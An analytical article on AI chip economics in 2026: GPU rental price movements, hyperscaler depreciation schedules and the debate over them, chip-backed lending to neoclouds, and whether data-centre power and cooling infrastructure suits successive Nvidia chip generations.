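In late November two accounts of the market seemed to contradict each other. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and that rents for the B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen by more than 60% since its launch (东方财富网, *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租*, 2026). Within two weeks, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to a summary of the article in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026).

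Both accounts can be true. Kress was describing renewals of old leases, some of which customers had probably signed when rents were near their low, and "up to twice" is the top of the range, not the average. Hopper also includes the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its rent rose much more than the H100's in the autumn. The B300 figure compares November with the chip's launch, while The Information was describing new contracts for the newest chips and comparing November with October.

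Ornn's index shows that a price can be falling while still well up on the year. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reports that by 23 or 24 November the B300 had fallen 24% from its mid-October peak, to $10.87, the H200 had fallen 16% since 11 November, to $6.53, and the B200 had fallen 9% since 8 November, to $9.07. The B200 was still about a third more expensive than in early September.

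The clearest sign of a surplus came from SpaceX, which rents out chips on short contracts. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports from a SemiAnalysis client note that SpaceX had cut the rent on small Blackwell clusters from $15 or more per chip to between $10 and $12, about what its largest customers were already paying. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on some 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. SpaceX had more reason than most to seek tenants early, because it expected a large delivery of new chips in 2027 and wouldn't want the old ones standing idle.

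Elon Musk confirmed the cuts but said that SpaceX's average GPU rental price was still rising. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), prices were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters. Musk had an obvious interest in saying so, since SpaceX rents out chips. But the split is plausible, because the large connected blocks needed for training are harder to find than scattered servers.

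财联社 gives two causes for the surplus. The new US rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies in overseas data centres left some providers without customers and sent chips back towards the American market. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres then made AI companies less eager for new chips. Some developers had also reserved too much capacity. Brokers told The Information, in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that AI start-ups had quietly begun trying to rent out what they had spare.

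The rule probably explains less of the fall in rents than the headlines suggested. It came out in mid-November, a month after the B300's rent had peaked. The capacity it released also looks modest. The head of General Compute, a neocloud, told TechCrunch that perhaps one gigawatt would return to the market, which is enough to power about 480,000 GB300s. Parekh quotes a JPMorgan estimate of 16.3 million for all AI chips shipped in 2026. Сизов reports that Ornn's head of markets called the drop in on-demand rents a one-time decrease, and that Silicon Data's head of research saw no effect on demand. In the week to 28 November, rents for the H100, H200 and B200 rose again, and only the B300's fell.

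The fall in rents on multi-year contracts is harder to dismiss. A customer who signs for three to five years has to guess what chips will rent for in 2028 or 2030, so a large drop in contract rents while hourly rents hold steady suggests that customers expect chips to be plentiful later. But the evidence for this drop is thin. Apart from The Information's report, it comes mainly from one buyer, the chief executive of Featherless AI, who had leased B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below October's average.

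There were also signs of trouble on the demand side. Developers charge for AI by the token, a word or part of a word, and Kress said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. A chip whose output sells for 60% less has to produce two and a half times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue. Use did grow enormously, and one marketplace, OpenRouter, was handling 35 times as many tokens a week as a year before. But Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that growth in spending on AI had slowed sharply, most of all among the companies that used it most. Developers were paying more for chips while earning less per token, which they can't do forever. This affects old chips most because they produce fewer tokens per hour, although more efficient models and software raise their output too.

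### Economic life follows the supply of new chips

Economists define an asset's depreciation as the rate at which its rental value falls with age. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, apply this definition to AI models and find that a leading model's share of revenue on a large marketplace halves within twelve weeks because rivals release better ones. A better model can serve almost any customer on the day it comes out, but a better chip can displace old ones only as fast as factories produce it and data centres install it. An old chip's economic life is therefore longer when new chips are scarcer relative to demand.

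Under the rule for spare power, how long a chip stays worth running depends heavily on how fast its rent falls. If the rent falls at a steady rate from its current level *r*, it reaches the running cost *c* after ln(*r*/*c*)/δ years, where δ = −ln(1 − *d*) and *d* is the fraction by which the rent falls each year. An A100 that rents for $1.35 and costs $0.40 to run has 21 months left if its rent halves every year, and almost five and a half years if its rent falls by 20% a year. If rents stop falling, the chip is worth running until it breaks.

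Between 2023 and October 2025, the rent for an H100 fell by roughly half each year. If that had continued, it would have reached the assumed running cost of $0.70 in early 2027, and owners with spare power would have begun switching off chips little more than four years after the design's launch. But in late November 2026 the H100 was renting for about $3. Even if the rent went back to halving every year from then, it would not reach $0.70 until the end of 2028, so one year of shortage had added about two years to the chip's economic life.

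How long an old chip stays in use also depends on what is in short supply. When new chips are scarce, owners keep old ones running even in full data centers because they have nothing to replace them with, but when power is scarce and new chips are plentiful, they replace old chips sooner, even if computing power as a whole is expensive. In September 2026 an H100 rented for about half as much as a B200, and by late November for less than a third. The H100's own rent had barely changed, but the case for using limited power on it instead of a B200 had become much weaker.

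Forecasts for 2027 disagree about whether chips or the data-centre capacity to run them will be scarcer. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia indicated in late August that it might fall about $100 billion short of demand for its products the following year. JPMorgan expected total shipments of AI chips to rise by 43%, to 23.3 million. By December, *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (中财网, 2026) reported concern that chip makers would deliver more chips than data centres could install. If they do, owners of full data centres will have new chips to choose from and good reason to remove their H100s, which will stay in use only if someone else has power for them.

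## Depreciation schedules and loans secured on chips

The price an owner paid for a chip does not affect whether the chip is worth running now. But the owner still has to record that price as an expense and, if it borrowed the money, repay the lender. The loans probably matter more than the accounting for how many chips companies buy and who ends up owning them, though investors have argued mostly about the accounting.

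### How straight-line depreciation works

Hyperscalers generally spread the cost of their servers evenly over the book life, a method called straight-line depreciation:

yearly expense = (cost − expected resale value) / book life

Suppose a company buys $600 million of servers, rents them out for $250 million a year for six years, and spends $40 million a year running them. It expects the servers to be worth nothing at the end.

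| $ million | Each of years 1–3 | Each of years 4–6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash left after running costs | 210 | 210 | 1,260 |
| Profit with a three-year book life | 10 | 210 | 660 |
| Profit with a six-year book life | 110 | 110 | 660 |

A longer book life shifts profit into the early years without changing the total. If a company buys the same amount of equipment every year, this effect eventually disappears, because a sixth of the cost of six batches is the same yearly expense as a third of the cost of three. The effect persists if spending keeps growing, since most of the company's servers are new. A six-year book life makes the yearly expense 35% lower than a three-year one if spending grows by half every year, and 44% lower if spending doubles every year.

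Companies can also change a book life partway through. They then spread the remaining cost over the years left in the new life and leave earlier years' accounts unchanged. If the company in the example began with a three-year life and switched to six after two years, it would spread the remaining $200 million over four years. Its yearly expense would fall from $200 million to $50 million, half of what it would have been with a six-year life from the start. If it had instead begun with a six-year life and cut it to four after three years, it would have to record the remaining $300 million in a single year.

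National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) notes that US rules let a company choose any systematic and rational depreciation method, including one that records more of the cost early on, when chips tend to lose value fastest.

### How companies have changed their book lives

Companies commonly used to depreciate servers over three or four years. *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an article for investors (Cooper, 2026), reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have all since moved to five or six. Microsoft went from four years to six in July 2022, and in its annual report put the resulting increase in first-year operating income at $3.7 billion. Alphabet made the same change for its servers in January 2023 and reported $3.9 billion less depreciation for that year.

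Amazon and Meta then changed their depreciation schedules in opposite directions. Amazon had lengthened its servers' book life from five years to six in January 2024, but a year later it returned some of its servers and networking equipment to five. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the change to faster technological development, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025 and reduced its net income by $1.0 billion, according to Hudson Labs, which extracts data from company filings. Amazon also recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it decided to retire early. The head of its cloud business later said the company had never retired an A100 server. If that is correct, the equipment retired early included no A100 servers.

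In the same month, Meta lengthened the book life of most of its servers and network assets to 5.5 years, from the four to five years given in its earlier filings. The change cut Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share.

Meta's saving was larger than the change might suggest. edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* shows that Meta's servers and network assets had cost $68.4 billion by the end of 2024. Depreciating all of them over 5.5 years from the start, instead of five, would have lowered the yearly expense by at most $1.2 billion. The rest of the saving presumably came from assets that had been on shorter schedules and from spreading the remaining cost of older assets over more time.

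Newer companies also depreciate the same hardware over different periods. CoreWeave uses six years and its rival Nebius uses four, according to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), a newsletter article on the website of the venture capital firm Wing. Of the seven companies in Hudson Labs' list of recent changes to book lives, which includes smaller software and cloud firms, only Amazon shortened one.

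Much of the spending does not yet appear in depreciation figures, because companies start depreciating equipment only when they put it into service. At the end of 2025 Meta had $50.5 billion of assets under construction, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. Alphabet had $78.6 billion not yet in service, according to edgar.tools (2026). Those sums include buildings, but depreciation will rise steeply as the assets enter service, whatever book lives the companies choose.

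### The dispute over long book lives

In late 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, called the longer book lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The estimate assumes that the hardware's economic life is only two to three years.

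Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate their chips over four to six years because they have seen how long the chips stay in use. By 2026 it was saying that its most specialised chips could earn revenue for a decade, according to *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters story in Gulf Times. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software improvements can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips stay useful for longer, since Nvidia sells them and Microsoft owns a great many.

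The accusation of fraud is weak. Under US rules a book life is an estimate of how long a particular company expects to use its equipment, so two companies can honestly choose different figures for the same chip. Cooper points out that resale values can also narrow the gap in annual depreciation. A company that buys a $40,000 chip and expects to sell it for $20,000 after three years records $6,667 a year, the same as one that keeps the chip for six years and expects to get nothing for it. A company that picks too long a life will have to report a loss or a higher expense later, as Amazon did.

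Burry could be right about the size of the expense even if he is wrong about fraud, but a useful life of two to three years looks too short for the chips whose history is known. In December 2025, the A100 was more than five years old and still rented for about three times its probable running cost. The case for replacing H100s in full data centres did not become strong until the chip was four years old.

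Resale prices also fit a six-year life better than a three-year one. Data Gravity cites estimates that a running cluster two or three years old sells for 50% to 70% of the price of a new one. A six-year schedule leaves 67% of the cost on the books after two years and 50% after three, while a three-year schedule leaves 33% after two years and nothing after three. National Law Review gives a slightly lower figure for H100 systems, less than half the price of new ones by the third year. These estimates rest on few sales. The broadest public record of used data-centre GPUs covers 10,911 units that sold for $26.3 million over three years, an average of about $2,400 each, so most can't have been recent high-end chips.

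This evidence comes from years when demand was mostly strong, and Burry's forecast runs to 2028. A long surplus of new chips could still make his forecast look more reasonable.

Cooper thinks the argument about honesty has distracted investors from a flaw in the rules. International rules, unlike US rules, require a company to depreciate each major part of an asset over that part's own life, as airlines do with an aircraft's frame and engines. Suppose that 60% of a system's cost is for chips that last four years and 40% is for equipment that lasts ten. Depreciating the parts separately gives a yearly expense of 19% of the total cost for the first four years, while depreciating the whole system over six years gives 17%. The second method therefore makes early profits higher, even though nobody has misjudged anything.

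*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) separates three questions that people on both sides of the debate often conflate: whether a company is depreciating its chips too slowly, whether it is spending enough to keep up with its rivals, and whether the investment earns more than its cost of capital. Evidence that old chips still work bears mainly on the first question. A company could depreciate its chips over the right period and still lose money on them.

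The two sides also measure value differently. Nvidia and Nadella focus on what an old chip can still earn for its owner. Burry's case depends more on what it would cost to buy the same computing capability today, which falls quickly as chips improve. A chip that is still productive can therefore be nearly worthless by Burry's measure. Rajgopal adds three more measures: the original cost less depreciation, the price a buyer would pay now, and the yearly spending a company needs to hold its position.

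Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to find out how much an outsider could learn, and published the assumptions in a spreadsheet. Meta was a good subject because it didn't rent out computing power, which made its accounts easier to interpret, and because it had disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals had. Rajgopal wants companies to give investors enough information to test each of the three questions separately.

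On Meta's balance sheet, the total cost of servers and network assets rose from $68.4 billion to $98.0 billion during 2025, so at least 30% of the total was less than a year old at the end of the year. It will be several years before anyone can check a 5.5-year estimate of useful life against how long most of this equipment stays in use.

### When a company has to write chips down

If chips lose value faster than expected, their owner may have to record a large loss at once. Under the US test, as Rajgopal describes it, the owner adds up the cash it expects from using and finally selling the equipment, without discounting later years. If the total is less than the book value, the owner writes the equipment down to what a buyer would pay for it.

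Suppose servers have a book value of $20 million, and a buyer would pay $12 million for them. If the owner expects the servers to generate $27 million in cash, it records no loss. If that forecast drops to $18 million, the owner has to write them down to $12 million, a loss of $8 million. An owner may therefore record no loss after a large fall in market prices, but a sudden loss after a modest change in its forecast.

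The test usually covers a group of assets, so strong earnings from new chips can make up for weak earnings from old ones. It also relies on managers' forecasts, which Rajgopal says tend to be optimistic. Unlike US rules, international rules require companies to discount future cash flows, which should generally lead to earlier write-downs. A hyperscaler could therefore keep old chips on its books at well above their market price for some time without breaking any US rule.

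### What a book life changes in practice

Changing a chip's useful life in a company's accounts doesn't retire the chip or affect cash flow. The company's US tax bill doesn't change either, because tax law has its own depreciation schedules.

Longer depreciation schedules may give managers a reason to keep old chips running a little longer. If they scrap a server early, they have to report its remaining book value as a loss, and a longer book life makes that loss larger. The incentive is probably weak, because companies often leave such losses out of the adjusted profit figures they present to investors.

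A longer book life could also lead companies to buy more chips, if higher reported profits make investors more willing to fund the purchases. This effect is probably small for hyperscalers, which have paid for most of their AI equipment out of their own cash flow, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). Depreciation doesn't affect cash flow. The saving from Meta's change was also only a tenth of the growth in its server and network assets that year, and Meta told investors about it in advance.

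Neoclouds are more exposed. Depreciation takes up about half of their revenue and interest another fifth, according to CFi.CN's *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026), a summary of a research report. For a neocloud with those figures and a six-year book life, switching to four years would raise depreciation to about three-quarters of revenue. The same report estimates that a typical project stops covering its cost of capital if the chips actually last less than five years, whatever book life the company uses.

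Kshirsagar argues, with some justification, that long depreciation periods favour incumbents. A company that spreads its costs over six years can report a profit at prices too low to recover those costs in three, and a hyperscaler has other income to fall back on if its chips become obsolete early. But CoreWeave, a new entrant, also uses a six-year period. Incumbents benefit more from being able to buy chips with their own cash, while a neocloud has to repay its lenders on a fixed schedule whatever its accounts show.

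### How a chip-backed loan works

CoreWeave's loan of August 2023 became the model for later loans secured on AI chips. CoreWeave created a separate company to own H100s and hold the contracts with the customers who would use them. The investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone led a group that lent this company $2.3 billion. The customers had to pay whether or not they used the chips, and their payments were large enough to repay the whole loan before the lenders expected the chips to become obsolete. The separate company protects the lenders if CoreWeave fails, because CoreWeave's other creditors have no direct claim on the chips.

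Other neoclouds copied the arrangement. In *Chip-Backed Borrowing Boom Propels AI Computing Startups*, Kruppa counted more than $20 billion of such loans and reported that the London company Fluidstack had approval to borrow over $10 billion. Neoclouds most often borrow against five-year contracts, though CoreWeave has also borrowed against three-year ones.

According to Nishball and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells advice to lenders, banks size a loan so that the project's cash after running costs should be at least 1.3 times the payments of interest and principal. This usually allows a loan of 70% to 80% of the equipment's price.

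An 80% loan on a $42,000 Blackwell chip is $33,600. Repaying it in equal instalments over five years at 5.9%, the fixed rate on one of CoreWeave's loans in March 2026, takes about $8,000 a year. The lender would want the chip to earn $10,300 a year after running costs, or $1.18 an hour. If the chip costs $1.00 an hour to run, it has to rent for at least $2.18. The five-year contract prices that data-centre companies have disclosed work out at roughly $2.20 to $4.30 an hour for such a chip, so the cheapest contract would only just support the loan.

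The interest rate on a loan secured on chips depends mainly on who the borrower's customer is. In 2023 CoreWeave paid an estimated 11% to 14%. In March 2026 it borrowed $8.5 billion against a contract with Meta at 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight lending. Later loans backed by less creditworthy customers cost 4.5 points above SOFR, and those backed by three-year contracts cost 5.5 points, although the borrower and the hardware were much the same. Data Gravity searched one of CoreWeave's latest loan agreements for terms such as "appraisal", "residual value" and "loan-to-value" and found none. These lenders rely on CoreWeave's customers to pay and treat the chips as a fallback.

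### What lenders can recover in a default

The value of the chips matters if a customer stops paying and nobody else will rent them for enough to cover the loan payments. The table compares what a borrower would still owe on a five-year loan at 5.9%, as a share of the chips' original price, with the chips' book value on a six-year depreciation schedule.

| Years since purchase | Owed on an 80% loan | Owed on a 50% loan | Book value |
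|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 41% | 83% |
| 2 | 51% | 32% | 67% |
| 3 | 35% | 22% | 50% |
| 4 | 18% | 11% | 33% |

If a running cluster sold for 50% to 70% of its new price after two or three years, the sale would roughly cover what was still owed on a loan for 80% of that price. A sale of dismantled servers might not, because Data Gravity puts the likely proceeds at 30% to 50% of the new price, before deducting the cost of installing the servers elsewhere. A lender that sold dismantled servers after two years could lose up to two-fifths of what it was owed. A lender that had funded only half the price would be safe in almost every case.

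Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, argues that chips lose value faster than borrowers repay the loans on them. That was plausible in October 2025, when a composite of short-term H100 rents had fallen about 57% in two years. If the H100's value had fallen by the same percentage as its rent, it would have been worth 43% of its original price, less than the 51% of that price still owed on a loan that had covered 80% of it. Rents recovered during 2026, which has made the lenders' position much safer.

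Lenders have reason to avoid dismantling a cluster. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion debt deal xAI signed in June 2025. If xAI defaults, the lenders may take over its Colossus cluster and rent it to other AI companies until they have recovered their money. McNulty doubts they would want to, because a large cluster needs constant repairs by people who know its peculiarities, and those people could leave when the lenders take over.

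A lender's security also depends on whether it can physically reach the chips. In SpaceX's $43 billion deal of November 2026, another company buys Nvidia chips and leases them for five years to SpaceX, which must make quarterly payments whatever happens. According to *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026), lenders worried that SpaceX might launch some of the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess them, and that the lease might contain no written promise to keep them on Earth.

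A default is more likely to change who owns a chip than to take it out of use. Lenders recover more from a running cluster than from uninstalled servers, and the next owner can keep the chips running even at rents too low to repay their original price. Many defaults at once would lower the price of used chips and perhaps rents, but most of the computing power would remain.

### How lending limits chip purchases

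A neocloud can buy far more chips when lenders fund a larger share of the price. With $1 billion of its own money, it can buy $5 billion of equipment if lenders fund 80% of the price, but only $2 billion if they fund 50%. Any plausible change in book life would have a smaller effect.

Lenders have been reluctant to finance anything except long contracts with very creditworthy customers. Nishball and colleagues write that lenders have almost no interest in deals other than five-year contracts backed by a hyperscaler. This shuts out start-ups that want chips for a year or less, and the neoclouds that would serve them.

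Nvidia has tried to fill the gap by promising to rent chips itself if a neocloud can't find customers. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia guarantees $3.68 an hour in the first year and customers pay $6.75. Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52. If the neocloud has no customers, the guaranteed rent covers its loan payments but leaves it with little or no profit. The guarantee typically lasts six years, and banks can treat it much like a contract with a hyperscaler.

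In August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan with Blackstone, Apollo, KKR and others to finance $500 billion of computing infrastructure. It wanted lenders to rely more on the chips as collateral, and in some deals it would guarantee no more than 25% of their residual value. Bankers told Reuters they doubted the chips would hold their value long enough, and said Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal or find creditworthy customers to back the debt.

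Nvidia has been cautious about its chips' future value too. That same month it guaranteed up to $105 billion of the value of data centres for OpenAI, but the guarantee excludes Nvidia's own equipment. Data Gravity points out that lenders would need any guarantee from Nvidia most after a collapse in demand for AI chips, when Nvidia's own income would also have collapsed.

Credit tightened sharply in the autumn. Parekh reports that companies worldwide issued $23 billion of AI-related debt in September 2026, down from $113 billion in June. Monthly totals vary widely because single deals can be very large, and some borrowers could still raise tens of billions in November, as SpaceX's lease shows. But Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped lending to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres, and predicted that many of the more than 200 neoclouds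 would fail or merge. Musk was not a neutral observer, but the bankers who spoke to Reuters described similar caution.

The first big contracts are now coming up for renewal, which will show how well the loans of 2023 and 2024 were designed. So far the renewals of Hopper leases have favoured lenders, although one tenant, Anthropic, has decided to give up its H200s. If credit remains tight, neoclouds will have to buy fewer chips. Hyperscalers can keep buying with their own cash, so their share of the world's AI computing power would probably rise.

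## Buildings and power supplies that no longer fit the chips

A data centre can lose its value while the chips inside it are still sound. If the building can't power or cool newer chips, its owner has nothing suitable to install when the old ones stop earning enough. Sometimes chips instead arrive before a building is ready for them. At the Blackwell price and 10% return assumed above, a 72-chip rack waiting in a warehouse costs its owner about $80,000 a month.

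### How long each part lasts

Chips are the most expensive part of an AI data centre and among the shortest-lived. The lifespans below for the building, electrical equipment and cooling plant are engineers' rules of thumb, not measured records. Owners often replace such equipment before it wears out.

| Part | Rough working life | What usually ends its use |
|---|---|---|
| Building shell | 30 years or more | the site loses its tenants or its power |
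| Grid connection | no fixed end | the owner gives it up |
| Transformers | 30 to 40 years | new racks need more power or another voltage |
| Cooling plant | 15 to 25 years | new chips need liquid cooling |
| Network equipment | 5 or 6 years | new chips need faster links |
| Chips | 5 to 10 years | newer chips earn more from the same power |

A building that stands for 30 years could therefore hold five sets of chips if each set stayed for six.

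A data centre may not suit even its first set of chips perfectly, because construction takes so long. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that building one usually takes one to two years, and up to three if it is very large. Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips every two years. Meta began building its Hyperion campus in Louisiana at about the time Blackwell chips reached customers, and its leases there start in 2029. If Nvidia keeps to its schedule, two newer generations will be on sale by then.

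### Power and cooling per rack

Until recently, most data-centre racks drew less than 10 kilowatts, according to Data Center Dynamics. Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks draw about 120 kilowatts, and its Rubin racks can draw nearly twice that.

| Rack | GPUs | Kilowatts | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 systems in an ordinary hall | 16 | about 20 | air |
| H100 systems, Nvidia's reference design | 32 | over 40 | air |
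| B300 systems in a standard rack | 32 | about 56 | air |
| GB200 or GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 120 to 125 | mostly liquid |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | up to 227 | liquid |
| Rubin Ultra "Kyber", as announced in 2025 | 144 | 600 | liquid |

The figures for H100 and B300 racks come from versions of Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a guide for customers who build large clusters. Nvidia gives 227 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin rack at its highest power setting, but it started from 136 kilowatts in one set of inference tests, probably because operators can cap the chips' power.

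Racks have become denser because Nvidia wants as many GPUs as possible to work together as if they were one chip. It connects them with copper cables, which use very little power but carry signals only a little over a metre at the speeds required. Optical links reach much further, but in one abandoned Nvidia design they used half the power. If optical links improve, racks may not need to keep getting denser.

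Nvidia's Kyber rack shows how hard it is to plan data centres for future chips. Nvidia announced it in March 2025 for the second half of 2027, with a second rack beside each one for power and cooling. Data Center Dynamics judged that its 600-kilowatt draw was beyond the vast majority of existing data centres. A year later Nvidia showed a revised version. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputer hardware, thought it had half the GPU density but could not tell whether it would now draw 300 kilowatts. A developer who had already built for 600 kilowatts might have paid for capacity that Kyber no longer needs.

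Air carries too little heat to cool such racks. In a Rubin system, coolant that is three-quarters water enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, a post on Nvidia's blog (Parker, 2026). With that 10-degree rise, removing 227 kilowatts takes between five and six litres of coolant a second, or about 20 cubic metres of air a second.

Air cooling has no single power limit. Nvidia put the practical maximum for an ordinary air-cooled hall at two eight-GPU H100 systems per rack, with three or four possible in a hall designed for them. The changeover to liquid cooling came somewhere between the 56 kilowatts of a B300 rack and the 120 kilowatts of a GB200 rack. According to Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, an owner with weak air cooling can make up for it by spreading servers over more racks, which takes more floor space. That doesn't work for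 Rubin systems, which have no fans, so even a single Rubin server in an otherwise empty rack needs liquid cooling.

An older hall might have 1,000 rack positions with 10 kilowatts for each. Its total supply of 10 megawatts could run 44 Vera Rubin racks at full power, and they would take up less than a twentieth of the positions. But each rack needs more than 20 times the power that a position supplies, and the hall has no pipes for the coolant.

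### What a refit costs

The liquid-cooling parts inside a rack are a minor expense, at less than 2% of the price of a Blackwell rack. Morgan Stanley put them at $49,860 for a GB300 rack and $55,710 for its Vera Rubin successor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack*.

Work on the building costs far more. The owner has to add pipes, pumps, heat exchangers, outdoor coolers, and heavier cables and switchgear. The voltage may change too. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a reference design for Vera Rubin racks that raises the supply to 480 volts of alternating current. Kyber racks will use 800 volts of direct current from power racks beside them.

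The cost of a refit depends on what the building already has, but the cost of new construction is a sensible upper limit. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates imply that the real estate and power infrastructure of a 200-megawatt campus cost about $14 million per megawatt. A refit should cost less because the owner keeps the land, the shell and the grid connection.

The rent lost during a refit can matter as much as the building work. At the short-term rents of late November 2026, an H100 earned $1.61 per kilowatt-hour after running costs. Closing a hall full of them for a year would lose the owner about $14 million per megawatt, as much as the building and its power infrastructure had cost. Owners have good reason to refit one hall at a time, or to wait until rents for the old chips have fallen.

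Power-sharing software can let a data center run more racks on its existing power supply. Operators normally reserve enough electricity for every rack to reach its peak, although the racks rarely all do so at once. In Nvidia's tests, software that moved unused power between racks cut the reservation for a GB200 rack from 125 kilowatts to 90, which would let 39% more racks share the same supply. For Vera Rubin, the gain was 35%. Those tests covered inference. Training leaves less power to share because its GPUs tend to peak together. The site also needs enough space, cooling and network capacity for the extra racks.

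### Whether one generation's building suits the next

The move from H100s to Blackwell racks supports the view that a site built for one generation of chips is of little use for the next. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre business, told Data Center Dynamics that preparing the world's data centres for 120-kilowatt racks had been "a scramble".

The changes since then have been easier. A GB300 rack draws no more power than a GB200 rack, so a building with liquid cooling for GB200s can take GB300s with little work. It can also take Vera Rubin racks, which Nvidia designed to fit the same footprint as the GB300, but at full power a fixed supply would run only a little over half as many. The building would still do more computing in total if each Vera Rubin rack did more than about twice the work of an older one.

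Nvidia also still sells products for more conventional data halls. The B300 and an eight-GPU version of Rubin both come in standard racks with traditional power supplies. Nvidia puts eight of those Rubin systems in a 225-kilowatt rack, but customers can install fewer per rack to suit their sites, provided the sites have liquid cooling.

The view is therefore about right for air-cooled halls from the H100 years and too pessimistic for liquid-cooled halls built since. Kyber's direct-current supply will probably cause the next major incompatibility between existing halls and new chips. Even then, an owner could keep the grid connection but would have to replace the equipment between it and the racks.

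### Who would bear a loss at Hyperion

A building can also lose its value because its tenant leaves. At Hyperion, Meta and its investors have divided that risk by contract. In October 2025, Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to develop and own the campus. The funds hold 80% and Meta holds 20%. According to Meta (2025), the budget of about $27 billion covers buildings and "long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure". It doesn't appear to include chips, so Meta could presumably take its servers if it left. Fortune (2025) reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds that partly financed the project.

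Meta has committed to lease the campus for only four years, with options to stay for up to 20. Bisnow, a property news site, notes that leases on data centres of this size typically run for at least ten years. Rent for the first four years comes to $12.31 billion, less than half of what the campus will cost to build.

To make such a short lease acceptable to investors, Meta guaranteed the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves a building and certain other conditions are met, it has to pay the venture any shortfall between the building's value at that time and a guaranteed amount, which declines over the years. For example, if the guaranteed amount were $3 billion and the building were worth $2 billion, Meta would pay $1 billion.

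The guaranteed amounts add up to about $28 billion, slightly more than the development budget. Meta would therefore bear most of any early fall in value, although it owns only a fifth of the venture. Meta (2026) puts its maximum loss at $45.99 billion, including the rent, its own investment and the guarantee. It has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it doesn't expect to pay. Blue Owl's funds and the bondholders could lose money if the campus loses value after the guarantee ends, if the guarantee's conditions aren't met, or if Meta can't pay.

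Meta may also carry much of the construction risk. *Study*, a blog post by the anonymous investor findvalue23, says that Meta has to cover costs above 105% of the budget and start paying rent in June 2029 even if the buildings are late, though it gets credits for the delay.

The campus has grown since the deal. *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes plans to spend nearly twice the joint venture's original budget. Meta is using a similar ownership structure in El Paso, Texas, where BlackRock was raising $12 billion of debt for a data centre and would own 80% of it, according to *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026).

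Some of Meta's other leases commit it for much longer. As of March 2026, it had signed leases worth $183 billion that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres and with terms of up to 30 years. A tenant with a 30-year lease and chips that it depreciates over 5.5 years has to keep finding new uses for the building, or new tenants.

### Late buildings and long power contracts

Developers announce many more data centres than they build on time. Currence, an energy research firm, tracked 777 announced sites of more than 50 megawatts. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that developers had scheduled about 16 gigawatts to open in 2026, but that only about 5 gigawatts were under construction. Currence expected 30% to 50% of the year's capacity to be late. That estimate seems low, because the 11 gigawatts with no visible construction are over two-thirds of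 the total and such sites typically take 12 to 18 months to build.

Delays were common in 2025 too, when more than a quarter of the expected capacity missed its completion date and developers quietly postponed another 10%. Patrizio attributes the delays to local opposition and shortages of electricity and skilled workers. These mostly limit supply, so the delays are poor evidence that developers have built too much.

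Cancelling a project that has only been announced strands few assets. The developer may lose deposits, fees and some of the value of the land, but no building is left empty. A customer who has already ordered chips for the project may lose more. Delays to new projects also help the owners of older buildings, because customers with nowhere else to put their chips will pay more for space that is ready.

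The AI start-ups trying to rent out spare servers in late 2026 had surplus computing power in working buildings. The surplus would become a problem for a building's owner only if nobody took over the space when the tenant's contract ended.

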